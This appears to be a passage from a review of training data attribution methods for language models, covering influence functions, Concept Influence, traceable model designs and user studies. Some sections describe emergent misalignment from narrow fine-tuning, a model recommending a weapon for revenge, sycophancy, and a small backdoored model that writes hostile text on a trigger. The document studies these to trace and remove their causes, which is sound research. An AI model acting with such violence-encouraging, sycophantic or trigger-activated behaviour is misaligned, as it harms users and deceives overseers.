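A passage may also have taught the model how to do something without mentioning the subject of the query. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied this with two models from the AI company Cohere, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. They used EK-FAC to rank a sample of 5 million pretraining documents for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations.

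For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the top 500 documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% of the time with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared in the top 500, even when it was somewhere in the sample. The influential documents often showed how to do the same kind of calculation with different numbers, using formulas or code. For most of the slope questions, the top 100 documents contained several such procedures. Someone who asks why the model answered "21" to (7 − 4) × 7 probably won't find 21 in the top documents, and may wrongly conclude that the method failed.

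Ruis and colleagues checked their method by removing influential documents from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model and retraining it. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents chosen at random or by gradient similarity. This supports the method for fine-tuning, but the finding about procedures concerns pretraining, where they could not run the same retraining check.

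### Normalising the scores

Raw scores cannot be compared between queries. Grosse and colleagues asked their largest model to continue two famous texts, and in both cases the top-ranked passage contained the exact words. The score was 0.452 for three sentences of the Gettysburg Address but 0.009 for nine words from the opening of *Anna Karenina*. Part of the difference may be due to length, because a longer response usually contains more for a passage to explain.

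Ruis and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each score by the total loss on the response, which they call the response's information content. Suppose one passage scores 0.2 for a response with an information content of 40, and another scores 0.05 for a response with an information content of 2. The normalised scores are 0.005 and 0.025, so the passage with the lower raw score explains five times as much of its response. On this scale, single documents usually had much less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models rely less on any one document when they reason.

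This correction doesn't change the order of the passages for a given query, so the problem of large gradients remains. Dividing each score by the length of the passage's gradient solves it. In the earlier example, the scores become 0.02 and 0.4, and the related passage moves to the top. Chang and colleagues got much better results when they rescaled gradients this way.

Rescaling discards the size of the change each passage made to the model. That size may matter, since a passage can have a large gradient because the model predicted it poorly and learned a lot from it. Anyone reading the rescaled list should also read the original. A conclusion that holds for only one list depends on the choice of scale and should be tested by retraining.

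### Scoring tokens

The gradient of a passage is the sum of the gradients for its tokens, so the passage's score can be split into token scores that add up to the total. A program can colour the tokens by score to show readers which phrase contributed most.

The colours are easy to misread because the highlighted token is the one before the token the model was learning to predict. If a passage contains "President George Washington" and the model learned from predicting "George", the colour appears on "President". Grosse and colleagues also say they learned little from whether individual tokens had positive or negative scores. They recommend using the colours only to find the relevant part of a passage.

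A token's score also doesn't show what would happen if someone deleted the token. Each token's gradient depends on the text before it and, through the later predictions, on the text after it. For example, a model may gather information about a whole sentence at its full stop, which would then get a high score due to the other words. Grosse and colleagues describe two alternatives that come closer to deletion. One leaves the token out of the loss, and the other replaces the token's input with zeros. Both can be done for all the tokens in a passage at once.

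They also used token scores to filter out passages that looked irrelevant. For each passage, they calculated:

√(sum of squared token scores) / (sum of absolute token scores)

This ratio is 1 if all the influence comes from one token and 0.1 if it is spread evenly over 100 tokens. Grosse and colleagues treated passages as spurious if their ratio was above 2/3, roughly the value for influence spread evenly over two tokens. The filter makes the list more readable, but they do not know whether the passages it removes are errors or real influences, so anyone who uses such a filter should keep a record of what it removed.

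### Comparing with a control

A control query has the same format as the query of interest but different content. Passages that rank highly for both probably do so because of what the queries share. Sindlinger and colleagues applied this idea by subtracting the scores for an ungrammatical sentence from those for an almost identical grammatical one.

Ruis and colleagues' questions can serve as controls for one another. The researchers compared the scores of all 5 million documents for pairs of questions of the same type. In three of the four combinations of model and mathematical task, a document's influence on one question strongly predicted its influence on another with different numbers. This was not true of factual questions. A document that ranks highly for one slope question has therefore probably helped the model with slopes in general, but someone who looked at that question alone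 could mistake the document for the source of that particular answer.

Subtracting a control discards whatever the two queries share, which may be what the reader wants to find. For example, subtracting the scores for one slope question from those for another would mostly remove the documents from which the model learned to calculate slopes. The control should therefore lack the feature under investigation. For a reader looking for those documents, a better control would be a question about the same numbers that doesn't involve a slope.

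A researcher can also keep the query and change the passage. Grosse and colleagues wrote training sentences about an invented fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and estimated how much each would influence a model completing that statement. Sentences with different wording had a similar influence as long as the name came after the description. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and removing the description then made no further difference, so the remaining influence apparently came from the name alone.

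The same pattern appeared in translation. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, a passage with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116. With the order reversed, it scored 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. A reader would probably have judged both versions equally good sources.

This kind of test takes little computation because it only requires the gradient of each edited passage. It can show that a reader has misunderstood why a passage scored highly, but not that the score was right. Grosse and colleagues warn that a model might learn to connect the two orders during training in ways that influence functions do not capture.

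### Inspecting groups of passages

If a response depends on thousands of passages, it makes sense to ask what kinds they are. Ruis and colleagues found that code made up a far larger share of the documents with the highest scores for mathematical questions than of the training data as a whole. Code was also heavily overrepresented among the documents with the most negative scores, so although it clearly matters for these questions, it doesn't simply help.

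Kowal and colleagues group training passages with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes a model's activations using a few features from a large set. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text, so researchers can label it, for example, as "legal terms". Their program assigns each passage to the features it activates and adds up the influence scores for each feature.

In an example from Kowal and colleagues, a user asks a fine-tuned model how to get revenge. The model recommends a black-market weapon, describes where to aim it, and adds remarks about identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. When Kowal and colleagues grouped the results of ordinary influence functions, the top features included legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. The legal terms may explain those remarks, but none of these features explains why the model encouraged violence.

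If half the passages in a group have strongly positive scores and half have strongly negative ones, the group's total may be close to zero. A large group can also have a high total just because it contains many passages. Here, the features came from Gemma 3, not the Qwen model that gave the response. The labels can show what the passages have in common, but not whether the Qwen model used those shared features to produce its answer.

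### Replacing the response with a direction

Concept Influence, which Kowal and colleagues introduced in February 2026, estimates how a training passage affected a trait that many responses share, such as encouraging violence. An ordinary influence function estimates how the passage affected the probability of particular words, but responses that encourage violence can use many different words, and much of their wording has nothing to do with violence.

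The method represents the trait as a direction in the model's activations. Researchers often find such a direction by averaging the activations for responses that show the trait and subtracting the average for responses that do not. If *v* is the direction and a(x) is the list of activations at one layer for a response *x*, the strength of the trait is the dot product v · a(x). Kowal and colleagues put the gradient of this number in place of the gradient of the response's loss. If a positive score means that training on *z* strengthens the trait, the formula is:

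score(z) = −∇(v · a(x)) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

The method still needs responses to put into the formula. Kowal and colleagues took these from the fine-tuned model, had another language model judge how strongly each response showed the trait, and averaged the gradients for the highest-scoring ones. The wording of those responses still affects the result, but the goal is no longer to explain every word.

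Two simpler methods avoid gradients altogether:

- Projection Difference takes a prompt from the training data and lets the model write its own response before fine-tuning. It then measures how much further the training response lies along the direction than the model's own response does.
- Vector Filter measures only how far the training response lies along the direction.

Kowal and colleagues show that Projection Difference and Vector Filter can both be derived from Concept Influence by dropping terms. Both drop the correction for curvature and the part of the formula that describes how a change in the parameters carries over from one input to another. Vector Filter also drops the comparison with what the model already does. Suppose one training response measures 3.0 along the direction and the model's own response to the same prompt measures 2.8. For another prompt, the values are 1.5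 and 0.2. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher, although training on it would change little. Projection Difference subtracts the model's value from the training response's, so it scores the examples 0.2 and 1.3 and ranks the second higher.

The table shows how long each method took for 1,000 training examples and how long it would take for a million on the same hardware.

| Method | 1,000 examples | One million examples |
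|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds | 16 hours |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds | 39 hours |
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds | 13.4 days |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 13.5 days |

The times for influence functions and Concept Influence exclude estimating the curvature. Concept Influence therefore saves no time over ordinary influence functions, and the twentyfold speed-up that Kowal and colleagues report is for Vector Filter.

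### Results on data that causes misbehaviour

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. They used four datasets, each half ordinary examples and half bad ones. The bad examples contained extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. After fine-tuning a model on each dataset, they ranked the examples, removed some of them and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest. Another language model rated the new model's responses from 0 to 100 for how "evil" or sycophantic they were.

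For Qwen2.5-7B and the trait "evil", Concept Influence did better than the other methods on all four datasets. Removing the examples it ranked highest lowered the trait most, and removing those it ranked lowest raised it most. Sometimes a model trained on the top 10–20% of examples was more evil than one trained on the whole dataset. On the insecure code data, for example, training on everything gave a score of about 1, while training on a selected part gave one about ten times as high. No one could have predicted this from the labels "ordinary" and "bad", because some bad examples did far more harm than others.

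The simpler methods also beat ordinary influence functions when the bad examples resembled the behaviour in the test, as the opinions and medical advice did. They were less reliable on the mathematical mistakes, where Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. One solution claims that selling half as many clips as 48 means selling 96. The text doesn't look evil, so a method that only measures it along the "evil" direction detects little. Concept Influence can do better because it also estimates how training on the example would change the model.

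Results differed slightly for sycophancy. Projection Difference worked best for Qwen on the opinions and medical advice, possibly because the model was already somewhat sycophantic and this method accounts for that. On Llama 3.1-8B, ordinary influence functions did worse than the methods that use a direction.

When Kowal and colleagues regrouped the results for the revenge question using Concept Influence, the top features included slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. Almost all of these features' influence came from bad examples. Removing data by feature also changed the trait more when they chose the features with Concept Influence than with ordinary influence functions. They report that the top feature's score was nearly 2,000 times the highest score from influence functions, but this doesn't mean the feature was 2,000 times as important, because one score measures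 a change in activations and the other a change in loss.

Concept Influence uses only the chosen trait of a response, so it cannot explain why the model recommended a weapon rather than, say, spreading a rumour. The method also needs a direction that represents the trait accurately. If a direction for "evil" mostly captures rudeness, the method will find rude passages. Before running attribution, a developer can check the direction by pushing the model's activations along it and reading what the model writes.

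The user also has to know which trait to look for. Kowal and colleagues tried to remove this requirement, using a 33-million-parameter model they had trained to write hostile text whenever a prompt contained a trigger. They compared the model's features before and after this training and picked out the new ones, without using knowledge of the trigger. They ranked the training examples by their influence on these features. On a measure where a random order scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1, the ranking from the best set of features scored 0.946. This is promising, but the model was very small and the behaviour was obvious.

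### Models built to be traceable

Another approach is to design the model so that its outputs are easier to trace. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, July 2026) introduced one such design, PRISM. A PRISM model differs from an ordinary language model only at the last step, where the ordinary model turns its final activations directly into a score for every possible next token.

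PRISM first compares the final activations with a large set of learned patterns called prototypes. It selects the few that are most similar and adds them together, each weighted by its similarity. Anything the prototypes do not account for goes into a remainder. The score for each possible next token is then:

score = contribution of the remainder + sum of the contributions of the active prototypes

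One of Ley and colleagues' examples is the sentence "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little ___". If the score for "glue" were 5.0, with 3.2 coming from a prototype for repairs, 0.6 from another prototype and 1.2 from the remainder, turning off the repair prototype would lower the score to 1.8. This figure is exact because the score is the sum of the contributions.

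To connect the prototypes with training data, Ley and colleagues add loss terms that pull each prototype towards the activations of real text, and those activations towards their nearest prototype. For each active prototype, the system can retrieve the training passages whose activations lie closest to it. A language model writes a short label for the prototype based on these passages and the tokens the prototype makes more likely.

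The models had between 130 million and 1.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 50 billion tokens. Their average accuracy on standard tests was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of comparable ordinary models, and sometimes higher. Ley and colleagues report that attribution was about 500 times as fast as with existing methods that used the same amount of memory. They also added prototypes to an already trained model, but the prototypes were clearer when the whole model trained with them from the start. Developers therefore have to choose this design before training to get its full benefit.

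*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) followed in August and presented Steerling-8B, which uses named concepts instead of prototypes. Both projects involve the company Guide Labs. The team built a system that labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts, then trained the model to pass its activations through a layer that separates these concepts from everything else. As in PRISM, each concept contributes separately to the output, and a user can strengthen or weaken that contribution without retraining the model. For any part of a response, the system shows the relevant words in the prompt, the concepts involved and similar training data.

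Steerling-8B performs within about 10% of the average of similar open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation for training. Because of this difference in training, we can't tell from the comparison how much the design reduces performance. Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept layer. They found that the layer slightly reduced performance, and that the reduction did not grow as they increased the computation a thousandfold.

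### Whether retrieval shows causation

With both PRISM and Steerling, anyone can test whether a component affects an output by turning it off and seeing what changes. The passages retrieved as closest to that component are weaker evidence, because finding them has the same limits as any other comparison of activations.

A prototype moves throughout training, so the passages closest to it at the end may not be the ones that moved it most. The layers below the prototypes also learned from the whole corpus, so a passage may have taught them to recognise that a sentence is about repairs without ever being close to the repair prototype. Madsen and colleagues themselves warn that finding information in a model's activations does not prove that the model uses it, and a similar caution applies to passages retrieved by similarity.

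PRISM can estimate an effect of training, not just similarity, by computing influence functions for the prototypes instead of for all the parameters. Ley and colleagues show that this makes the Hessian easier to handle. The scores presumably still miss much of a passage's effect on the layers below the prototypes.

One check is to add passages to the index that the model never saw in training. If the system retrieves them as often as comparable passages from the training data, retrieval alone cannot be evidence of influence. Dagli and colleagues ran a similar test with copied mathematics problems, and AirRep found the copies whether or not the model had memorised them. Adding unseen passages requires no retraining, but it cannot replace a removal test.

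If most of a token's score comes from the remainder, a list of active prototypes clearly explains only a small part of the prediction. A display of the prototypes should therefore show the remainder next to them.

### From unwanted behaviour to a new dataset

Kowal and colleagues worked on OpenAssistant, a public collection of more than 10,000 human-written conversation trees, and followed a problem from its discovery to a retrained model. About 2–3% of the data is toxic.

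They began with Qwen2-7B, a model with little training in following instructions, and fine-tuned it on the English conversations. The data made the model more useful, raising its score on a test of conversation and instruction following from 38 to 67. It also made the model slightly more harmful, raising its "evil" score from about 0.5 to about 2.3 on the same 100-point scale as before.

The researchers then ranked every training example by its estimated contribution to the "evil" trait and fine-tuned the original model again on different shares of the examples ranked safest. Vector Filter gave the best result. With only 5% of the data, the model still scored 67 for following instructions and 0.8 for evil. This selection avoided about five sixths of the increase in harmful behaviour without making the model less useful.

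This may be all that matters to a developer who wants a better model, but it is weaker as an explanation of where the harmful behaviour came from. The researchers dropped 95% of the data, although only 2–3% was toxic, so most of what they dropped was probably harmless. They also found that the model became less safe as the amount of training data grew, so a small selection may be safer partly because it is small. And the method that worked best measures only how the model represents a training response, not how training on that response would change the model.

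To turn the ranking into an explanation, a developer would have to make a specific claim, such as "the toxic conversations caused the increase", and test it by removing only those conversations. The comparison should be a model trained without the same number of random conversations, preferably on the same topics. Both versions should be trained with several random seeds, and tested on prompts that played no part in the ranking. The possible results would mean different things:

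| Evil score without the toxic conversations | Evil score without random conversations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same | The toxic conversations contributed to the increase |
| Falls | Falls by as much | The smaller amount of data explains the fall |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The toxic conversations did not matter, or other examples had the same effect |

If the score stays the same, the developer can look for near-copies and related examples, add them to the group and repeat the test. If the score falls only part of the way to 0.5, the claim is incomplete, and the size of the fall shows how much of the increase the claim explains. The same test works for a claim that began with a feature label, a prototype or a reader's impression of the top ten passages, as long as the claim identifies which examples to remove.

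## Whether people without machine-learning training can use the results

Retraining a model can test a claim about its training data, but most people who receive an attribution result will have to judge it by what they see on a screen. A doctor deciding whether to believe an answer, a novelist deciding whether to ask for payment, or a safety inspector deciding whether to report a fault may have only a list of passages or a summary of that list. Researchers have rarely tested whether people can judge results this way. The closest evidence comes from interviews, studies of students and model developers, and experiments with explanations that resemble attribution.

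### What practitioners ask for

*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* reports 2023 interviews with ten people who worked with machine learning outside academia, in fields such as health care and recruitment. Six built models and four used them. None knew of attribution as a technique, so they were reacting to a description of it when they gave their opinions.

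The four end users mainly wanted to know when to trust the system. One of them used a chatbot to learn about unfamiliar subjects and could not judge its replies because the subjects were unfamiliar. When the interviewers described attribution, the chatbot users hoped the training examples would tell them more about their question or teach them to ask better ones, but attribution isn't designed to do either.

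One end user, a doctor, had worked with heat maps that highlight parts of a medical image. A map might mark the base of the lungs with a diagnosis of a collapsed area, but the doctor still did not know why the system had ruled out fluid around the lung. The doctor thought similar training cases might help in deciding how much to trust a prediction, but hardly had time to look at explanations and called going back and forth with the system "absolutely unrealistic". Reading ten training passages of 512 tokens each, nearly 4,000 words in total, would take about a quarter of an hour.

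The developers were more interested, because they spent much of their time finding and correcting faulty data. One doubted that a single example from a large dataset would be informative and wanted to know about whole collections. The interviewers concluded that attribution suited developers better than end users, and they studied developers next. However, they had recruited the participants for these interviews through their own contacts, and four end users are too few to represent doctors, let alone the public.

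The next study, *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 31 people between June and August 2024, all with experience developing models. Participants imagined working on two products, an app that identifies birds and a system that scores credit applications. For each product, a mock-up of a debugging tool showed one wrong prediction and the training examples most relevant to it. They could choose what "relevant" meant and how many examples to see, and then submitted the settings they found most useful.

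| Setting | Choices, both products combined |
|---|---|
| Change to the training data | Giving an example ten times the weight 39%, removing it 38%, changing its label 23% |
| Measure of the model's behaviour | Loss 48%, probability of the correct class 26%, probability of the predicted class 26% |
| Number of examples | Ten 64%, three to nine 36%, one or two 0% |

Only the preference for ten examples was statistically significant. Most attribution research examines how removing one example changes the loss, but no participant submitted that combination. One participant said the loss was not very intuitive.

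Ten was also the highest number on offer, so some participants may have wanted more. The survey measured what people preferred, which may differ from what would have helped them find the cause of an error. Some participants tried every setting and submitted the one that improved the model most. The result may not apply to language models, because reading ten pages of text takes much longer than the few seconds a person needs to look over ten bird photographs.

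The written answers suggest that no single kind of change was the clear favorite because participants chose according to what they thought had gone wrong. Those who suspected that the training images were too alike wanted to collect new ones. A ranking of existing examples is little help with that, because it doesn't score examples outside the dataset. Someone without machine-learning training might blame the top-ranked examples for an error when the real cause is a gap in the data.

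### What an attribution tool displays

*LLM Attributor* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a free tool that turns attribution scores into an interactive display. It runs in a computational notebook, a document that combines program code with its results. The user selects a phrase in the model's answer, and the tool lists the two training examples with the highest scores and the two with the lowest. The user can extend each list to ten and click on an example to read it in full. Next to the lists, the tool shows keywords from the examples and a chart of the scores for the whole training set. The user can also edit the answer and compare the results for the two versions side by side.

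Lee and colleagues illustrate the tool with two invented users. One, Megan, is a developer whose model sometimes gives the cause of the 2023 wildfires in Hawaii as "dry weather" and sometimes as "directed-energy weapons", a conspiracy theory. She uses the tool to compare the training examples linked to each phrase. The top example for "directed-energy weapons" is a social media post that spreads the theory, while most of the examples for "dry weather" have little to do with the fires. She deletes the post, adds reliable articles and fine-tunes the model again. The model then gives accurate answers.

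The comparison gives Megan something to act on, which a list alone might not. But she deleted the post and added new articles at the same time. The articles might have corrected the model even if she had kept the post, so the better answers do not confirm that the post caused the bad ones. To find out, she would have to delete the post without adding anything.

Louis, who is preparing a finance course, wants to check his model's definition of an initial public offering. He finds a high-scoring training example that contains the same definition and decides that the answer is credible. A non-expert could easily make this mistake, since the model could also have learned a false definition from its training data. The example quotes Wikipedia, which Louis could have checked directly.

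LLM Attributor's display also looks equally convincing when the scores are poor, because it would show a wrong source with the same kinds of keywords and charts as a correct one. Lee and colleagues compute the scores with a version of DataInf that combines several checkpoints. In tests by Li, Zhao and colleagues, plain DataInf ranked a text about recycling paper as the top source of advice on insider trading.

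Lee and colleagues built the tool for developers, and using it requires some Python. OLMoTrace requires no code, but it shows text matches instead of influence.

### Explanations written by a second model

A language model could describe the results in plain English for people who can't read the charts. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) tests this with a web application for exploring OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. One page shows which words of the prompt affected the answer, another compares the prompt with known types of task, and a third traces the answer through the model's internal features. A larger model that can also read images receives each chart with some of the underlying data and writes an explanation.

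Because that model can make mistakes, ELIA checks its text. The same model splits the explanation into separate claims. A program then compares claims about numbers with the data, and the model itself judges the more general claims by fixed rules. In total, 628 of 667 claims (94%) passed, with rates from 87% to 100% depending on the type of explanation. On the page about the prompt's words, about one claim in nine failed.

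These checks compare the text with the analysis, so a faithful description of a misleading chart would pass. Some of the judgements are also generous. According to one explanation, high activations in the last layers suggested that the model was confident in its answer. The checker accepted this because late layers generally combine information into a final output, but that has no clear bearing on confidence. The evidence for the traced features themselves is better. When Eidt and Feldhus turned them off, the model's output changed much more than when they turned off random features.

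The training data gets less attention. A feature called Influence Tracing converts the user's prompt into an embedding and retrieves the most similar documents from Dolma, OLMo's training corpus. Despite its name, the feature does not estimate influence. It does not use the model's answer, so for the prompt "The capital of France is" it would retrieve the same documents whether the model replied "Paris" or "Lyon".

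Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, who spent about an hour with it and answered three multiple-choice questions on each page. Those with little experience of language models averaged 95% correct, those with moderate experience 98%, and the most experienced 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the system made the analyses easier to understand whatever the user's experience.

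The study supports little of that conclusion. A score of 95% on nine questions is less than one mistake for every two people, which leaves little room to show a difference between groups. No group saw the charts alone, so the students might have done as well without the written explanations. With 18 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for experienced users.

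The participants studied computer science, so even those new to language models had probably met vectors and networks before, unlike most lawyers or novelists. They still often relied on the person running the session for context. They found the heat map of the prompt's words confusing and rated it the hardest to use of anything in the study, but they praised a three-dimensional map that they could explore.

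ELIA's results are encouraging for interactive displays, but the paper barely addresses attribution. Someone could add written explanations to influence scores, although these would introduce their own errors. If 6% of claims were wrong and errors were independent, a summary with ten claims would have a 46% chance of containing at least one error, and a non-expert would have no obvious way to spot it.

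### Marked sources can raise trust in a wrong answer

In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) studied how people react when a system marks the source of an answer. The source was a document supplied with the question, as in retrieval-augmented generation, not training data. But a display of training passages could look much the same to a user.

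The 104 participants worked for one large technology company, in 20 countries and in jobs that included sales, design and engineering. They all saw the same question, which asked what films Beyoncé starred in and with whom. They also all saw the same answer, which the researchers wrote to be about half wrong, next to a Wikipedia paragraph that they were to treat as accurate. One design numbered the paragraph's sentences and added reference numbers to the answer. Another highlighted the parts of the paragraph that the answer drew on. Participants rated each design from 1 to 7.

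| Design | Trust in the system | Ease of judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No marking | 2.63 | 4.29 |
| Reference numbers | 3.40 | 3.81 |
| Highlighted source | 3.23 | 3.81 |

All four differences from the unmarked version were statistically significant. People trusted the system more when it marked its sources, even though the answer was just as wrong and they found it harder to check. Some said the markings overwhelmed and distracted them. They still preferred both designs to the unmarked version, so asking users what they like is a poor way to choose a display.

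It worked better to colour each part of the answer by how well the document supported it. Trust ratings rose here too, and participants also found accuracy easier to judge with three of the six colour and number schemes. The 17 people who had initially thought the answer fairly accurate lowered their trust once they saw the errors marked. This suggests that users benefit more from seeing which parts of an answer lack support than from seeing where it came from.

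The order of the displays weakens the comparison. Everyone saw the plain version first and the source markings last, after six displays that pointed out the errors. By then, participants' ratings may have reflected an impression that the system was honest about its mistakes. Participants also rated how easy it felt to check the answer, but nobody measured whether they checked it correctly. Even the highest average trust rating was below the middle of the scale. Still, these results give no evidence that a list of sources alone makes people more critical.

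### Experiments with similar examples

Researchers have run more controlled experiments on example-based explanations, which show a user training examples that resemble the case at hand. These studies mostly use images and select examples by similarity instead of influence, but they are the closest evidence on how people use training examples to judge a model.

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), Casolin, Salim and Newell asked 274 people to identify birds in photographs. About half were psychology students, and most of the rest did paid tasks online. For each of 12 photographs, participants chose a species using reference pictures, saw an AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on seven of the 12. One group saw only the AI's suggestion. A second group also saw the two training images whose activations were most similar to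 those of the photograph, a third also saw highlighting on the parts of the photograph that mattered most, and a fourth also saw the similar images with highlighting.

| Explanation | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighting | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar images | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
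| Similar images with highlighting | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that any explanation helped people rely on the AI more appropriately than no explanation did. The two groups that saw training images were more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Most of this would not have been visible from final accuracy alone, which differed by only 1.5 percentage points between people who saw similar images and people who saw no explanation.

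The same participants then took a different test, based on a framework that Colin, Fel and colleagues published in 2022. Under that framework, an explanation is good if it helps people predict what a model will do. Participants saw four new photographs with explanations and had to predict which species the AI would suggest. Training images seemed to help, but at least one of the two images always showed the species that the AI had chosen, so a participant could succeed by recognising the bird. The images gave useful information about one prediction, but success with them doesn't show that the participant understood the model well enough to predict its behaviour without them.

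*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports a better result from an earlier experiment. The AI was right on 62.5% of cases, and on both tasks tested, people who saw similar examples did better than either the AI or people working alone. Highlighting the important features of a case did not have this effect, apparently because it made people follow the AI whether it was right or wrong.

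Differences in design may explain the conflict. Casolin and colleagues point out that the earlier study showed labels with the examples and had participants think aloud. A label can expose a mistake. If the AI calls a bird a sparrow but the most similar training images are labeled "finch", the user has reason to doubt the AI. Thinking aloud makes people spend time on each example, which a busy user might not do. A display of training passages may therefore need to include information about their reliability, such as who wrote them, and give the user some reason to read them.

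Unwarranted confidence could do more harm in medicine. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) tested explanations that named features of an image or showed typical cases. Participants were fairly confident in the model when it was right, with or without an explanation. When it was wrong, their confidence tended to rise with more explanation, and they became more willing to accept its errors.

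Machine-learning training does not guarantee success either. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) tested heat maps on people who knew the field and found no evidence that the maps helped them choose the better model or predict how a model would respond to a changed input. The study was too small to rule out a slight benefit. Eidt and Feldhus also cite evidence that non-experts struggle with such displays, including a 2022 study by Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues on how people interpret highlighted words.

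Training examples pose a particular problem because the reader has to guess what the example and the new case have in common. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) discusses a photograph of a tiger that influenced a prediction about another image. A person might assume that the stripes mattered and expect the model to treat other striped animals the same way. If the model had relied on something else, such as the background, that expectation would be wrong even if the photograph was a faithful result. With text, a reader could just as easily assume that a passage's subject mattered when the model had learned its format.

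### Trials with the people who would use it

No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given faithful attributions to lay users, rights holders or auditors and measured what those people could do with them, though one may exist outside the computer science literature or inside a company. The nearest recent work is a proposal by Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*. They say "human-centric" refers to the purpose of attribution, not to research with users.

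Wührl and colleagues base their framework on the fact that people want different things from attribution. Authors, readers, publishers, online platforms and AI companies would negotiate what attribution should achieve in a particular setting, then choose what to trace and how to rank the results. A novelist may care about style or plot structure, an academic about individual claims, and a programmer about the method a piece of code uses. A fiction writer might want payment, while an academic might accept a citation. Wührl and colleagues suggest that independent experts explain the technical options to everyone involved, and that interviews or focus groups could help establish what each group wants.

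They also think similarity may be the easiest kind of attribution for people to grasp. A negotiator who doesn't know how similarity differs from influence could easily accept similarity scores as proof of use, or reject a real influence because the passage looks unrelated to the output.

### Access to the training data

A separate barrier is that commercial services keep their training data private. Wührl and colleagues note that authors therefore can't tell whether a company used their work, which makes it hard to object or ask for payment. Users who want to avoid plagiarism can't check whether a generated sentence closely follows someone else's, although the terms of service may hold them responsible if it does.

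If companies disclosed which datasets they trained on, people could answer some questions without attribution scores. For example, if a company published a searchable list of its sources, a novelist could check whether it had used her books, though not whether they had affected a particular output. Some developers already publish all their training data, which makes tools such as OLMoTrace and ELIA's document search possible.

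A company could also keep its data private and run attribution on request, but outsiders would then depend on its choice of method and settings. If it owed money for each influential passage, it would have a reason to prefer a method that found few. An independent auditor with access to the model and data could repeat the calculation, or retrain a smaller model without the disputed texts. Even then, a writer whose text is in dispute would need someone to explain the result.

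### A user test that could settle more

A better experiment would use a language model small enough to fine-tune hundreds of times, so that the researchers knew the right answers. It would recruit people without machine-learning training and randomly assign them to five groups. One group would see only the model's answers. The other four would also see ten training passages for each answer, with a different kind for each group: random examples, text matches, faithful attributions, or faithful attributions with a written summary.

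To find faithful attributions, the researchers would remove candidate groups of passages, fine-tune the model again with several random seeds and keep the groups whose removal changed the answer most. This matters because participants might otherwise fail only because an attribution method had given them the wrong passages. Each comparison between groups would answer a different question:

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
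|---|---|
| Random examples and no explanation | Whether showing any passages changes how people behave |
| Text matches and random examples | Whether it helps if the passages are on the subject |
| Faithful attributions and text matches | Whether it helps to know what affected the model |
| Attributions with and without a summary | Whether a summary makes them easier to use |

A summary might persuade people without informing them. To test this, a sixth group could see random training examples with an equally fluent summary. If that group became as confident as the group given summaries of faithful attributions, the confidence would be due to how the summaries were written.

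Participants would read an answer and a group of training passages, then estimate the probability that the answer would change if the model had been trained without that group. The groups should be new to them, because otherwise they could assume that every passage shown affects the answer. Some groups should contain one of several copies of a fact, and others all of the copies, to test whether people realise that removing a single copy may not change the answer.

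The score for each estimate would be the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, while someone who is always 90% confident and is right nine times out of ten averages 0.09. Testing 20 answers, with five groups of passages for each answer and five random seeds for each group, would require 500 fine-tuning runs. At ten minutes each, these would take about 83 hours on one processor.

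**Finding planted faults.** The researchers would alter 30 of 3,000 training documents and give every participant the same search box and 15 minutes to find them. A participant who marked 20 documents, 15 of them faulty, would be right about 75% of the marked documents but would have found only half of the faults. Some faults should be visible in the text, such as a changed name, and text matches may be enough to find these. Others should show mainly in the model's behaviour, like the mathematical mistakes that made Kowal and colleagues' models more "evil".

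**Calibrated trust.** Participants would answer a question using a short reference sheet, see the model's answer and any explanation, and then answer again, as in the bird experiment. The model should be wrong about half the time. The researchers would count how often people adopted a correct answer from the model and how often they kept their own correct answer when the model was wrong. A two-minute limit per question would be closer to a doctor's usual working conditions than an hour with a facilitator.

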